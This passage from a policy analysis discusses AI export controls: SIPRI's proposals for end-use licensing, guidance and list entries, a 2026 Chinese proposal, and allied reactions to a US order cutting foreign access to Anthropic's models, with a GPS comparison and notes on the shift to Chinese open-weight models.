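One of SIPRI's four main suggestions is for states to say more clearly which end uses of AI should trigger a licence, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. A government can do this quickly, without waiting for a consensus that includes Russia. It would help the seller of a recognition system, who usually knows what the customer is building. It would help much less with a general model, whose seller may not know the end use, and not at all with published weights, which have no particular customer.

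**Interpretive guidance** would take the least work of the four. A dozen worked examples like BIS's garage-door opener, but about labelled images and fine-tuned networks, would settle many routine cases. They would also show where governments disagree. If Germany's examples treated a dataset as controlled and Italy's treated it as uncontrolled, exporters would at least know each country's position, but the controls would still differ. The guidance would help most if several governments wrote it together.

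New list entries would give exporters more certainty if they had measurable limits. SIPRI suggests facial recognition as a candidate. The Chinese proposal shows how difficult the measuring is. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, reports that the proposal would require a licence for systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall. Recall is the share of fakes that the system finds. A detector might find 99 of 100 fakes made with last year's tools but only 70 of 100 made with this year's, so the same detector could need a licence under one test but not the other. A facial-recognition entry would have the same problem, because a system could score differently on passport photographs and street-camera images. The entry would need to specify the test as well as the score, and somebody would have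 to keep the test up to date.

Such an entry would also do little if good facial-recognition software were already free to download. It makes more sense for systems that depend on data few people have.

SIPRI also suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, including those likely to commit serious human rights abuses. This would cover general models, datasets and test reports without listing them, and Britain showed that a government can do it when it widened its own control in 2022. But Britain's control depends on officials learning about a sale before it happens, and they are more likely to hear about a shipment of machine tools than about a download. A control that depended on the exporter's own knowledge would cover more transfers, but it would penalise companies that ask questions and favour those that avoid finding out.

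### How allies reacted to the June order

Most of the governments whose businesses lost access because of the order to Anthropic are US allies. At the G7 summit in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, objected that Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. He argued that this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. According to Mondaq, he said this at a lunch attended by Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI.

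Woodward and Rogoyski make the general argument that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." They compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (Galileo, BeiDou and a revived GLONASS). Europe did this despite decades of alliance with Washington.

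Buyers have turned to other suppliers of AI. Mondaq reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base, and Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, uses DeepSeek V3. But Rakuten launched its model in March, three months before the June order, and OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Low prices and free weights probably explain most of the shift, and the order gave buyers one more reason to switch.

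The reply to Macron's warning is that buyers have no safe alternative. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and Mondaq finds only one company elsewhere, France's Mistral, that observers consistently describe as close to the frontier. Catching up is also harder than it was with GPS, which changed slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a leading model would cost between 8 and 43 times as much in three years as it does today.

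Woodward and Rogoyski also warned in August that China could restrict its models, and two months later China proposed to do so. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty this creates for Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen. These businesses are still better off than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June, because neither government can switch off weights that a company has already downloaded to its own computers. Under a Chinese restriction, a company would lose access to later versions but could keep using the model it has.

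Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries run models on computers within their own borders, keep open-weight models in reserve, share the cost of larger projects with neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce the leading models. A guarantee would be the quickest of these to arrange, and the US government has shown that it can exempt named organisations from a licence requirement. But the organisations it approved on 26 June were American, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any guarantee can be fully credible.
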